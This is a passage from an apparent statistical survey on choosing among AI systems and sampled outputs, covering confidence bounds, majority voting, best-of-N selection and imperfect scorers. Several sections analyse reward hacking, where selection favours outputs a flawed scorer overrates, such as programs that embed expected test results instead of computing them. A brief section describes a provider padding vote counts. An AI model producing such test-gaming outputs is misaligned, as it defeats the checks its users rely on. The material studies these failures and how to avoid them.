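where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Roughly, α is the share of the variance that comes from values common enough to show up in the sample. F's ordinary outputs account for only 0.16% of its variance, so for the purpose of a confidence interval at δ = 0.05, 1,000 trials of F are worth about 1.6. At about 30,000 trials the disasters are no longer too rare to count, and α jumps to 1. The best possible interval has a length proportional to σ√(ln(1/δ)/(nα)). But the data can't reveal α. Hammouda and colleagues prove that an interval valid for all distributions down to some α must be that long even when the actual distribution is easier, so the developer has to assume a value.

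For selecting a system, Agrawal and colleagues assume a known limit on the average of X², or of another function that grows faster than X. Their procedure resembles Track-and-Stop but uses the whole observed distributions. Its expected number of samples matches the lower bound as δ goes to zero, but only slowly. In a simulation of four heavy-tailed systems with means of 2.5, 2.0, 1.67 and 1.0, the procedure needed 28 times the lower bound at δ = 0.001 and 16 times at δ = 10⁻⁸.

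### The rule of three

Instead of averaging disasters into a score, the company can record whether each output is a disaster. Their frequency p is a mean of zeros and ones, so the company can bound it without knowing how bad a disaster is. If n independent trials produce none, the company can rule out any p for which such a clean record would have had a probability below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies

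(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after zero failures in n trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the company wants 95% confidence that the limits for four systems all hold at once, the 3 becomes 4.4 by the union bound.

After 1,000 clean trials of F, the disaster rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is 30 times its actual value. If each disaster loses 1,000 points, that rate would lower F's mean by 3 points, so F's apparent lead of 0.02 over E doesn't establish that F is better. To show that disasters lower the mean by less than 0.02, the company would need to reduce the upper limit on the disaster rate to 0.00002, which takes about 150,000 clean trials. It would also need to know that a disaster never loses more than about 1,000 points, which it can't learn from any number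 of clean trials.

### Quantiles

Quantiles don't have this problem, because the share of outputs that score below a given threshold is an average of zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to it however extreme the scores are. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same bound for all thresholds at once, so the probability that any share observed in n outputs is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 outputs, all the observed shares are within 0.043 of the true ones with probability at least 95%. The true 10th percentile then lies between the observed 5.7th and 14.3rd percentiles. These two scores can be far apart if outputs are sparse in that region, because the inequality limits the error in rank, not in score.

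The guarantee does not extend to the ends of the distribution. *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2014) adapts Bahadur and Savage's argument to bands that contain the whole curve of shares with a chosen confidence. For a 95% band from n results and any score x, the upper limit on the share of outputs below x is less than s with probability at most 0.05(1 − s)⁻ⁿ. For s = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this is 5.5%, so at least 94.5% of the time the band allows for a disaster as rare as F's at a given score, however low. The bound reaches 1, and so stops restricting the band, when s reaches the rule-of-three limit of about 3/n.

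A company that ranks systems by their medians or 10th percentiles gets the same ranking whether F loses a thousand points in a disaster or a million. This insensitivity helps when some of the data are corrupted, but here the size of those losses is the reason to prefer E.

### A good system from an unlimited pool

Sometimes there is no fixed list of candidates, as when a developer can generate new prompts indefinitely, and the best possible prompt may be so rare that it never comes up. In *Asymptotically Optimal Quantile Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits*, Gong and Sellke (2023) therefore aim to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a system whose mean is no more than ε below the cutoff for the top fraction η of the pool. The fraction η allows for the rarity of the best systems. The tolerance ε is needed because systems on either side of the cutoff may be almost equally good, and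 telling them apart could take any number of trials.

A simple plan is to draw enough prompts to include a good one and then compare them all. For η = 0.05, 72 random prompts include at least one from the top 5% with probability 97.5%. With equal testing, the earlier Hoeffding bound gives 3,181 trials per prompt, or about 229,000 in all, to pick one within 0.05 of the best of these with the same probability. A smaller δ raises both the number of prompts and the trials per prompt, so the total grows with the square of ln(1/δ).

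Gong and Sellke avoid paying twice by splitting the work into two phases:

1. Test many prompts moderately, on the order of ln(1/δ)/η of them, to estimate how good a prompt in the top fraction is.
2. Draw new prompts one at a time, test each one more thoroughly, and accept the first whose average comes within ε/3 of that estimate.

The second phase usually ends after on the order of 1/η prompts. The expected total is at most a constant times

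ln(1/δ) ln(1/η) / (ηε²),

which exceeds a known lower bound only by the factor ln(1/η). The result assumes nothing about how quality varies across the pool, but each reward must lie between 0 and 1. With a fixed budget, the required number of trials grows slightly faster than ln(1/δ), and η has no effect on its leading term as δ goes to zero.

### The best single output from several sources

A developer who wants one excellent output can draw from several systems and keep the best. Disasters then do no harm, provided that the developer scores every output correctly before using any of them. The trouble is at the top of the range, where the best outputs may be too rare to find. David and Shimkin (2015), in *The Max K-Armed Bandit*, assume known constants A and β such that, for small ε, each source produces an output within ε of its own maximum with probability at least Aε^β. For a single source,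 N draws all miss this region with probability at most (1 − Aε^β)ᴺ, so

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (Aε^β)

draws are enough. With A = β = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 60. When β = 1, the cost grows with 1/ε instead of the 1/ε² needed to estimate a mean, since one lucky draw settles the matter.

With four sources, the developer can take 60 draws from each, 240 in total, without knowing which is best. David and Shimkin's adaptive algorithm stops drawing early from sources whose maxima look low. It saves draws when δ is very small and most sources are clearly poorer than the best, but its safety margins are so wide that in this example it can't stop until it has drawn over 700 outputs from a single source. Surprisingly, their lower bound rises when several sources have nearly equal maxima, because an algorithm then wastes draws finding out which is best. Drawing from a random source each time can then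 work better.

### Returning several plausible winners

When the data can't separate the leading candidates, the selector can return all of them. Suppose the company has tested each of its four coding assistants on 200 separate tasks. By the earlier bound, the probability that any rival leads the best assistant by w or more in the sample is at most 3 exp(−200w²), which is 5% for w = 0.143. So if the company keeps every assistant within 0.143 of the sample leader, it keeps the best one with probability at least 95%, whatever the true gaps are. It will usually drop D and keep B and C. It can then choose among the remaining assistants by price or speed, or test them further.

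Painsky (2025), in *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*, applies the idea to benchmarks made up of many datasets. He defines the best algorithm as the one most likely to win the next dataset. Let p̂ be the share of the n datasets won by the current leader. The set contains every algorithm whose share of wins is at least p̂ − D, where for large n

D = 2z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. This formula assumes a single best algorithm. Painsky also gives a version that is valid for any n and allows ties, and he proves that when the top two are nearly equal, no valid cut-off can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

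He applied the method to three published comparisons:

- Among 36 classifiers on 121 datasets, random forest won 26%, AdaBoost 14% and the third-placed algorithm 8%. The set contained only the first two. An older test based on average ranks left 28 of the 36 not significantly worse than the leader.
- Among 20 regression methods on 57 datasets, AutoGluon won 35% and the runner-up 9%, so AutoGluon was the only member of the set.
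- On the 36 datasets of the TabZilla benchmark, the top three won 27%, 27% and 23%, and the set contained every algorithm.

Counting wins requires no assumption about tails, because each dataset contributes one win whatever the margin. Win counts therefore don't reflect how badly an algorithm loses. If F beats E on most tasks but deletes a customer's data on one, the deletion counts as one loss, and F can be the only member of the set even though its mean is lower.

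## Choosing among sampled answers with a reliable checker or a majority vote

Once the company has chosen an assistant, it can draw several answers to the same question and keep one. The number of draws it needs depends mainly on whether it can recognise a correct answer. If it has a reliable checker, one correct answer among the draws is enough, but a majority vote works only if the correct answer appears more often than any wrong one.

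### With a perfect checker

Suppose that each draw is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All N draws are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so at least one is correct with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A perfect checker finds a correct answer whenever at least one draw is correct. If draws are independent and each is correct with probability p, keeping the probability of failure to at most 5% takes 6 draws when p = 0.4 and 299 when p = 0.01. When p is small, the number is about 3/p, which is the rule of three solved for the number of draws.

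Some answers are easy to check perfectly. Anyone can verify the factors of a number by multiplying them, and software can verify every step of a formal proof. A short test suite is an imperfect checker because a wrong program can pass it.

The formula applies to one question at a time. If the company put assistant D's average rate of 0.60 into the formula, it would expect five draws to include a working program 99% of the time. But D always solves half of the tasks and solves each of the others with probability 0.20. The actual figure is

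0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.84,

because the extra draws are wasted on the tasks that D always solves.

### Self-consistency and the gap

Self-consistency selects an answer without a checker. The developer samples several answers, ignores the reasoning that led to each, and keeps the most frequent final answer. This suits questions with short answers, such as a number, but is harder to apply to programs because two correct programs rarely have the same text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early success on GSM8K, where voting over 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

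Voting can work even when most of the answers are wrong. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) reports many sampled answers to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. On one problem, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was right in only 17 of 85 attempts, but the correct answer was the most common. On another, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was right in 45 of 160 attempts, a higher share, but a wrong answer won the vote. The outcome of a vote over many answers depends on the gap Δ, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one.

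*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this gap to compare voting with best-of-n. The analysis assumes that the correct answer is the most likely one, so Δ > 0, and that only the correct answer gets the highest reward, so the reward is a perfect checker. Under these conditions, voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples and best-of-n needs on the order of 1/Δ.

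To see why 1/Δ² votes are enough, pick one wrong answer and count +1 for each vote for the correct answer, −1 for each vote for the wrong one, and 0 for any other vote. The sum is the correct answer's lead, and after n votes its expected value is at least nΔ. Each vote's value has a range of 2, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(the wrong answer ties or leads) ≤ exp(−2(nΔ)² / (4n)) = exp(−nΔ²/2).

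With a single rival, n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² votes therefore keep the error below δ. This is the threshold that Huang and colleagues state for any number of rivals. Their proof relies on an inequality that leaves out the number of possible answers, and that inequality is false when there are many. The union bound is safer. With m rivals it gives

n ≥ 2 ln(m/δ) / Δ².

A group of rare wrong answers can be counted as a single rival to the correct answer, provided that their total probability is no higher than that of the most likely wrong answer. If the whole group gets fewer votes than the correct answer, so does each answer in it.

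Fewer votes are not enough in general. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the correct one with probability (1 + Δ)/2 and the wrong one with probability (1 − Δ)/2. After 1/Δ² votes, the correct answer's expected lead is 1/Δ, and the standard deviation of the lead is also about 1/Δ. For a small Δ, the wrong answer then wins about 16% of the time.

In best-of-n, each draw gives the correct answer with probability at least Δ, so n draws all miss it with probability at most (1 − Δ)ⁿ ≤ exp(−nΔ). So ln(1/δ)/Δ draws are enough, half the number in the theorem. Best-of-n does need on the order of 1/Δ draws when the correct answer's probability is barely above Δ and all the other answers are very rare, because 1/Δ draws then miss the correct answer about 37% of the time.

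Huang and colleagues treat the condition on the reward as harmless because the answer probabilities themselves would be a reward with the right maximum. But a developer does not know these probabilities and can only estimate them by sampling answers and counting them. The theorem therefore shows how much a perfect checker helps a developer who has one, but gives no reason to expect the same advantage from a reward model that makes mistakes.

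### An example with a gap of 0.1

Suppose that assistant A gives the correct answer to a question with probability 0.4 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.3, and spreads the remaining 0.3 over many rare answers. For an error of 5%, the theorem gives

2 ln(20) / 0.1² ≈ 600 votes, or

2 ln(20) / 0.1 ≈ 60 checked draws.

With the rare answers grouped as a second rival, the union bound raises the number of votes to 738. The exact formula for a perfect checker gives 6 draws.

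The figure of 60 is so high mostly because the theorem uses Δ = 0.1 instead of p = 0.4. A perfect checker rejects every wrong answer, so the probability of the most likely wrong answer doesn't matter. The unnecessary factor of 2 accounts for much of the remaining excess.

The 600 votes are also more than the company needs. A normal approximation gives a requirement of about 190. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, which makes the requirement about 2.2 times larger here. Another factor of 1.4 arises because the inequality doesn't account for the 30% of votes that go to neither leading answer. These votes make the lead less variable, so fewer are needed.

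In this example, voting takes about 30 times as many draws as checking, instead of the 10 times we would expect from the theorem. If the two leading probabilities were 0.36 and 0.34, the company would need about 4,700 votes but only 7 checked draws.

A small gap is less of a problem when the correct answer is itself rare. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, study procedures that certify an answer as the most likely one with error probability at most δ. They prove that, in the worst case for a given p and Δ, the expected number of votes is at least a constant times

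ln(1/δ) × (p/Δ² + 1/p).

The first term accounts for the samples needed to separate the answer from its closest competitor, and the second for those needed to rule out a competing answer that has not yet appeared. If p = 0.11 and every other answer has probability at most 0.01, the bracketed sum is about 20, while 1/Δ² is 100.

### When the most likely answer is wrong

If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the correct answer has probability 0.3 and the wrong one 0.4, more votes make the company more likely to get the wrong answer. A single draw is correct 30% of the time, a vote of 50 about 20%, and a vote of 190 about 5%. With a perfect checker, nine draws would still find the correct answer with probability above 95%.

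*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates the two sources of error. It treats an answer's share of the n votes as an estimate of whether the answer is correct, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. For an answer of probability p, the mean squared error is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For the wrong answer in the example, this is 0.24/n + 0.16. Additional votes shrink the first term and leave the second unchanged.

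This happens often on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 answers from each of two small models on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Taking a majority vote of 64 answers instead of a single answer lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains per question were larger than the losses. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by only 10 points, but if it answers correctly 40% of the time, voting can raise its accuracy by 60.

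The two percentages overstate the harm. A vote over 64 answers uses essentially all the answers Bahuguna drew for a question, so a question counts as harmed whenever a wrong answer wins and the correct one appears at least once. If the correct answer appears exactly once, voting lowers accuracy on that question by less than two percentage points. Still, the result contradicts the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy always improves with more votes.

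Even when the sampled answers strongly agree, the company may not be able to trust the most frequent one. Bahuguna tested a rule that accepts the most frequent of eight answers if at least 75% of them agree, and otherwise takes 64 votes. The rule used about a third fewer draws than taking 64 votes on every question, but was no more accurate. On the questions with the strongest agreement, the most frequent answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

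Neither of these models uses extended reasoning before answering, but reasoning models have a related problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two independently drawn wrong answers more likely to match. Agreement between a reasoning model's answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are correct. Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not significantly beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

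### Stopping when the vote is clear

Using the same number of votes for every question is wasteful when some questions have a large gap and others a small one. The developer doesn't know the gaps in advance but can estimate them as the votes come in. The method in *Best-of-∞* draws one answer at a time and stops when the evidence for the current leader is strong enough, or when it reaches a maximum number of draws. It tries to match the result of an infinitely long vote, which is where the name comes from.

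Komiyama and colleagues measure the evidence with a Bayes factor. Let P be the probability, given the votes so far, that the current leader really is the most likely answer, and let s be the number of different answers seen. The Bayes factor is approximately

s × P / (1 − P).

The method estimates P by simulating answer probabilities that fit the observed counts, with a small allowance for answers that have not appeared yet. With the experiments' settings, one, two and three identical answers give Bayes factors of about 14, 37 and 89, and a two-to-one split gives about 4. With a threshold of 30, the method would stop after two identical answers but continue after a two-to-one split.

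If the threshold and the maximum number of draws both grow without limit, the method returns the most likely answer with probability 1. The number of draws is still at most on the order of 1/Δ², up to a logarithmic factor, where Δ is now the gap in probability between the two most likely answers, whether or not the most likely one is correct. The method saves draws by stopping early on easy questions.

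Komiyama and colleagues tested the method on 11 models and four mathematics and science benchmarks, using at least 80 stored answers for each model and problem. For GPT-OSS-20B on the MATH500 benchmark, an average of 3 votes per problem matched the accuracy of a fixed 10, and about 10 matched a fixed 100. The saving in computation was smaller than the saving in votes, about two- to fivefold, because the problems where the method stops early also tend to need shorter answers.

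Majority voting that stops early still has an accuracy limit, because the most frequent answer is sometimes wrong. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B averages 74.4% with a single answer and would reach 90% with unlimited votes, since its most frequent answer is wrong on three of the 30 problems. With five answers per problem, voting scored 85.4%, while a perfect checker would have scored 91.0%. Sampling until the perfect checker found a correct answer, up to five draws, would have taken about 1.6 draws on average. Reward models and AI judges, which can err, did worse than voting in this test.

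The Bayes factor threshold does not guarantee any particular error rate. CITE, the method of Ota and colleagues, does. The developer names an answer before the vote, and CITE certifies it as the most likely one with a probability of error of at most δ, however long the vote runs. It divides δ equally among three checks:

1. It places an imaginary bet on the named answer against its leading rival. The stake starts at 1, grows by a fixed percentage with each vote for the named answer and shrinks by the same percentage with each vote for the rival. If the rival is at least as likely, the stake does not grow on average, so it has at most a δ/3 chance of ever reaching 3/δ. (CITE averages over several percentages, because the best one depends on the unknown gap.)
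2. It computes a lower limit on the probability of the named answer.
3. It computes an upper limit on the probability of any answer that has not appeared. For δ = 0.05, this limit is about 0.12 after 50 votes.

CITE stops when the stake has reached 3/δ and the lower limit is above the upper limit. The certificate concerns only which answer the model is most likely to give, so if that answer is wrong and the developer has named it, CITE will eventually certify it.

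*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents E-RWSC, a method that tests each answer as it appears and certifies the first one shown to have a probability above one half. The developer does not have to name an answer in advance. A reward model guides the size of the bets, and a poor one can delay the certificate but not invalidate it. In the paper's experiments, E-RWSC was more accurate than CITE and used fewer tokens on average. But it requires an absolute majority, which is stricter than requiring a lead over every rival. The correct answer in the earlier example would not qualify, because its probability is 0.4.

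If the company buys its answers from a provider that also runs the stopping rule, the provider may have a reason to prolong the vote. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can generate and charge for more answers than the rule requires, while making each extra one look necessary.

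## Choosing among sampled outputs with an imperfect scorer

For most tasks, the company has a scorer that is usually right, such as a short test suite or a reward model, but no perfect checker, and the answers are too long to put to a vote. As N grows, best-of-N with such a scorer often improves at first and then gets worse, because a larger sample is more likely to include an output that the scorer badly overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes best-of-N as simple, usable with almost any model and requiring no extra training, but prone to this failure when the reward model is flawed.

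### How selection changes the outputs

A scorer can be accurate on typical outputs and inaccurate on the outputs that win. Suppose that no two outputs have the same score, and let u be an output's percentile by score among everything the system could produce, as a number between 0 and 1. For a single random output, every value of u is equally likely. The winner of N independent draws has a percentile of at most u only if all N draws do, which has probability uᴺ. The winner's percentile therefore has density

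N·u^(N−1).

When the highest-scoring of 100 sampled outputs is chosen, 63% of winners come from the top 1% of scores. Selection itself causes this shift toward high scores, so it occurs even when the tasks in use match the test tasks exactly.

At u = 1 the density is N, while for a single draw it is 1 everywhere. Selection therefore makes any kind of output at most N times as common as it was, and the scorer's average error can grow by a factor of up to N. It comes close to that limit when all the errors lie in a slice of top scores much thinner than 1/N. (The winner's score is then also an inflated estimate of its quality.)

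Suppose that on one task, 20% of assistant A's programs are correct and score 0.9. Another 1% are wrong but score 1.0, perhaps because they contain the expected test results instead of computing them. The remaining 79% are wrong and score 0. Best-of-N returns a correct program if it draws none of the overrated programs and at least one correct one, which has probability

0.99ᴺ − 0.79ᴺ.

This is 0.20 for a single draw and peaks at about 0.83 at N = 14. It falls to 0.37 by N = 100, and beyond 160 draws the company would do better picking a program at random. Yet the scorer looks good in an ordinary test, where it scores a correct program above a wrong one almost 99% of the time.

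### Coverage and the cost of scorer error

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the voting theorem) use two quantities to express how much quality a selector must lose because its scorer is imperfect. One is ε², the scorer's average squared error on the system's ordinary outputs, which in the example is 0.20 × 0.1² + 0.01 × 1² = 0.012.

The other is coverage. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the system produces output y, and let π\* be the output distribution of an ideal selector. The coverage coefficient C is the average of

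π\*(y) / π_ref(y)

over the ideal selector's outputs. If the ideal selector returns a random correct program, each correct program is five times as likely to come from it as from assistant A, so C = 5. A higher C means worse coverage, because the system rarely produces what the ideal selector would return.

Huang and colleagues prove that no selection rule can guarantee an average loss below

¼ √(C·ε²),

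however many outputs it draws. (The result covers values of C from 16 up to the largest that the system allows.) A simple case shows why there must be such a limit. Suppose that a system's outputs fall into 20 equally likely groups, all with the same score. In one group the true quality is 0.447 higher than the score, and in the others the score is exact. The average squared error is then 0.447²/20 = 0.01, and an ideal selector that draws only from the better group has C = 20. A selector who sees only the scores can't tell which group is better. Under any rule, there is some group that it picks at most one time in 20, and if that happens to be the better one, the average loss is at least 0.42. The general bound for these values is only 0.11, but it doesn't depend on the outputs dividing up so neatly.

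For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the loss. When quality lies between 0 and 1 and N is somewhat larger than C, the loss is at most on the order of

C/N + √(N·ε²),

apart from a logarithmic factor in C/N. The term C/N falls as more draws make it likelier that one of them is as good as the ideal selector's choice. The term √(N·ε²) follows from the density of the winner's percentile. Selection multiplies the average squared error by at most N, and the average error is at most the square root of the average squared error.

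The best compromise is an N on the order of (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a loss on the order of (C·ε²)^(1/3), again up to logarithms. This loss shrinks as ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for all rules shrinks as ε. At ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046, more than four times ε. A better analysis of best-of-N couldn't close this gap, because for every N, best-of-N loses on the order of ε^(2/3) in some case with good coverage.

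The gap disappears if the ratio π\*(y)/π_ref(y) never exceeds a moderate number. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N then matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, once the largest ratio replaces C in that bound. In the program example, the ratio is exactly 5 for every correct program, and the same reasoning applies to any task where quality is pass or fail. The claim that best-of-N is suboptimal therefore concerns tasks with graded quality, such as the helpfulness of an answer.

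### Inference-time pessimism

A larger N helps best-of-N find good outputs but also makes it rely on more extreme scores. Huang and colleagues propose a rule called inference-time pessimism that separates these two effects. It has a parameter β that controls how much high scores count, so N only has to reflect the computing budget. The rule works as follows:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Give an output the weight w = max{0, (score − λ)/β}, and set the threshold λ so that the weights of the N outputs average 1.
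3. Draw new outputs one at a time, accept each with probability w/M, and return the first accepted one. Here M is the weight of an output with the highest possible score.
4. If none of N new outputs passes, return one further random output.

In the example with β = 0.05 and a large N, the threshold is about 0.67. A correct program has a weight of 4.67, an overrated one has a weight of 6.67, and the rest have a weight of 0. The rule returns a correct program with probability 0.20 × 4.67, or about 93%, and an overrated one about 7% of the time. Unlike with best-of-N, these probabilities stay the same as N grows further.

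The weights maximise the average score minus β times a penalty called the χ²-divergence, which is half the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over the system's outputs. This penalty is large when a selector makes a rare output much more common. Always returning one of the overrated programs would make them 100 times as common and give a penalty of 49.5, while always returning a correct program would give a penalty of 2.

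Once N is large enough, the loss under this rule is at most on the order of

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

With β = √(ε²/C), this matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In the example, β is about 0.05. The rule then needs on the order of √C/ε draws, up to a logarithmic factor, and more draws never raise the loss above the bound. Quality can still decline as N grows if it starts out better than the bound guarantees.

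But the company would usually not know C or ε, and a badly chosen β makes the results much worse. With β = 0.001, the rule in the example would return only overrated programs. With β = 0.5, it would return a correct program 48% of the time.

Huang and colleagues tested pessimism on GSM8K. With the reward model OASST, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while pessimism's kept rising. In a comparison using 8,192 draws from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N with OASST was 5.6% less accurate than a single answer, and pessimism was 0.9% more accurate, which is within the margin of error. With the larger reward model ARMO-RM, best-of-N gained 13.1% and pessimism 12.4%. Pessimism therefore helped when the scorer was poor, but did not improve on best-of-N when it was good. The comparison favours pessimism because it used the best β found for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N.

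### Win rate in place of average quality

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favourably than the earlier paper, which Block also worked on. They argue that average quality is often the wrong target, because people who judge essays or chat answers usually compare two at a time. Most reward models learn from such comparisons, so nobody observes quality as a number. Sriraman and Block therefore measure a selection rule by its win rate, the probability that its output is better than a random output from the same system, counting a tie as half a win.

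The scorer's error can also be measured by comparing pairs of outputs. For two random outputs, the error is 1 if the scores reverse their true order, ½ if the outputs tie in score or in quality but not both, and 0 otherwise. The average over random pairs is the pairwise error, ε_pw. In the program example it is about 0.012, almost the same as the squared error, but in general the two can differ widely. For example, multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or the output that best-of-N returns.

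Their coverage measure, E_M, is the average of max{0, π\*(y)/π_ref(y) − M} over the system's outputs. It measures how much of the ideal selector's distribution remains out of reach for a rule that makes no output more than M times as common. For the ideal selector in the example, E_M is 0.4 for M = 3 and 0 for M of 5 or more. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N loses at most on the order of

N·ε_pw·ln(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/ln(1/ε_pw),

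in win rate. They also prove that no rule can guarantee a loss below the order of M·ε_pw + E_M for the best choice of M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about the scorer and measure the loss differently. Suppose almost all of a system's essays have different qualities between 0.50 and 0.51, and one in 1,000 has quality 1. A selector that always returns the best of the ordinary essays has a win rate of 99.9%. Finding an exceptional essay every time would raise the win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points but would raise average quality by 0.49. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier lower bounds rely on rare, high-quality outputs, which have little effect on the win rate. They also show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average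 quality.

A company whose customers simply prefer one essay to another can reasonably use the win rate. If a few outstanding or disastrous outputs account for most of what is at stake, it should care about average quality, and the optimality of best-of-N for win rate is then little comfort. For programs that either work or fail, the choice doesn't matter. If the system succeeds with probability p and the selected output with probability q, the win rate is

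½ + (q − p)/2,

so a rule that improves one measure improves the other.

Neither theorem rules out reward hacking when N is large. The bound on average quality contains √(N·ε²) and the bound on win rate contains N·ε_pw, because selection can make a mis-scored output up to N times as common. In the example, the scorer's error is only about 0.012 by either measure, but best-of-100 returns a wrong program 63% of the time.

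Sriraman and Block propose a simple remedy, which is to draw N outputs and return a random one from the top 1/M by score. However large N is, this makes an output only about M times as common. The loss in win rate is at most on the order of

E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N.

With M = 5, the company would pick at random from the top fifth of the programs. When N is large, 95% of those are correct. For N = 100, this returns a correct program about 89% of the time, compared with 37% for best-of-N. M still has to suit the problem. With M = 100 and a very large N, the rule would almost always return an overrated program.

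They also prove that the loss in win rate under inference-time pessimism can be any number of times larger than under this rule, even with the best β. The example suggests one way this can happen. If the overrated programs scored 10 instead of 1.0, the order of the programs would not change, so picking from the top fifth would work as well as before. But the weights in inference-time pessimism depend on the size of the scores, so no value of β would give a success rate above about 64%.

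### Which outputs get the highest scores

An average error, whether squared or pairwise, doesn't show where the errors occur. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study this in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, for tasks where an output is either correct or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest score among the correct outputs exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones. With many draws, this depends on the extreme upper tails of the two score distributions.

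With only two draws, the scorer matters only if one output is correct and the other wrong. Going from one draw to two therefore improves accuracy exactly when a correct output outscores a wrong one more than half the time. Combining the two conditions gives four patterns:

| Does a correct output usually outscore a wrong one? | Which outputs dominate the highest scores? | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
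| Yes | Correct | Rises towards 1 |
| No | Correct | Falls at first, then rises towards 1 |
| Yes | Wrong | Rises at first, then falls towards 0 |
| No | Wrong | Falls towards 0 |

Accuracy can also settle somewhere in between if the two tails are closely matched. The program example follows the third pattern.

Suppose that the scores of correct outputs are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong outputs with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so the spread matters more and more as n grows. Reward hacking occurs when correct outputs have the higher mean but wrong outputs have the larger spread. The two maxima meet at about

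n\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

This formula ignores how many of the outputs are correct and gives only a rough estimate of the best N. It is also very sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, n\* is 23 when the standard deviations differ by 0.4 and about 268,000 when they differ by 0.2.

Even when correct outputs dominate the top scores, the probability of failure falls more slowly with an imperfect scorer than with a perfect checker as the number of draws, n, increases. With a perfect checker, doubling n squares the probability of failure, so 10% becomes 1%. Yano and colleagues find that when scores are normally distributed and vary more among correct outputs than incorrect ones, the probability of failure falls roughly as a power of n. If it falls as 1/n, doubling n reduces 10% to 5%.

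Yano and colleagues examined which case is common by using highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generating model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. If scores are normally distributed, this combination leads to reward hacking. Variance is only indirect evidence about the extreme tails, since low scores can also make it large. In simulations, which give more direct evidence, best-of-N accuracy often rose more slowly than with a perfect checker, and in some cases it levelled off or fell. Yano and colleagues also use n\* to stop sampling early. In tests with one reward model, this improved accuracy on the problems with reward hacking but not on those where accuracy kept rising.

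### Deciding how far to trust high scores

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust how cautiously they select an output for each prompt. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that the share of outputs scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). With κ = 0.1, only one output in ten billion scores above 0.9, while with κ = 1 one in ten does. They call the tail light when κ is small and heavy when it is large. Based on upper bounds on the loss, they favour bold selection for light tails, where high scores are rare, and cautious selection for heavy tails.

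The method chooses among the N outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to the weight

[1 + (α − 1)·score/λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ controls the overall strength of selection. As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(score/λ), a rule known as soft best-of-N. At α = 2 it increases linearly with the score. For λ = 0.1, an output that scores 1.0 gets 2.7 times the weight of one that scores 0.9 under the exponential rule, but only 1.1 times under the linear one. Best-of-Tails estimates κ from roughly the top √N scores and sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts.

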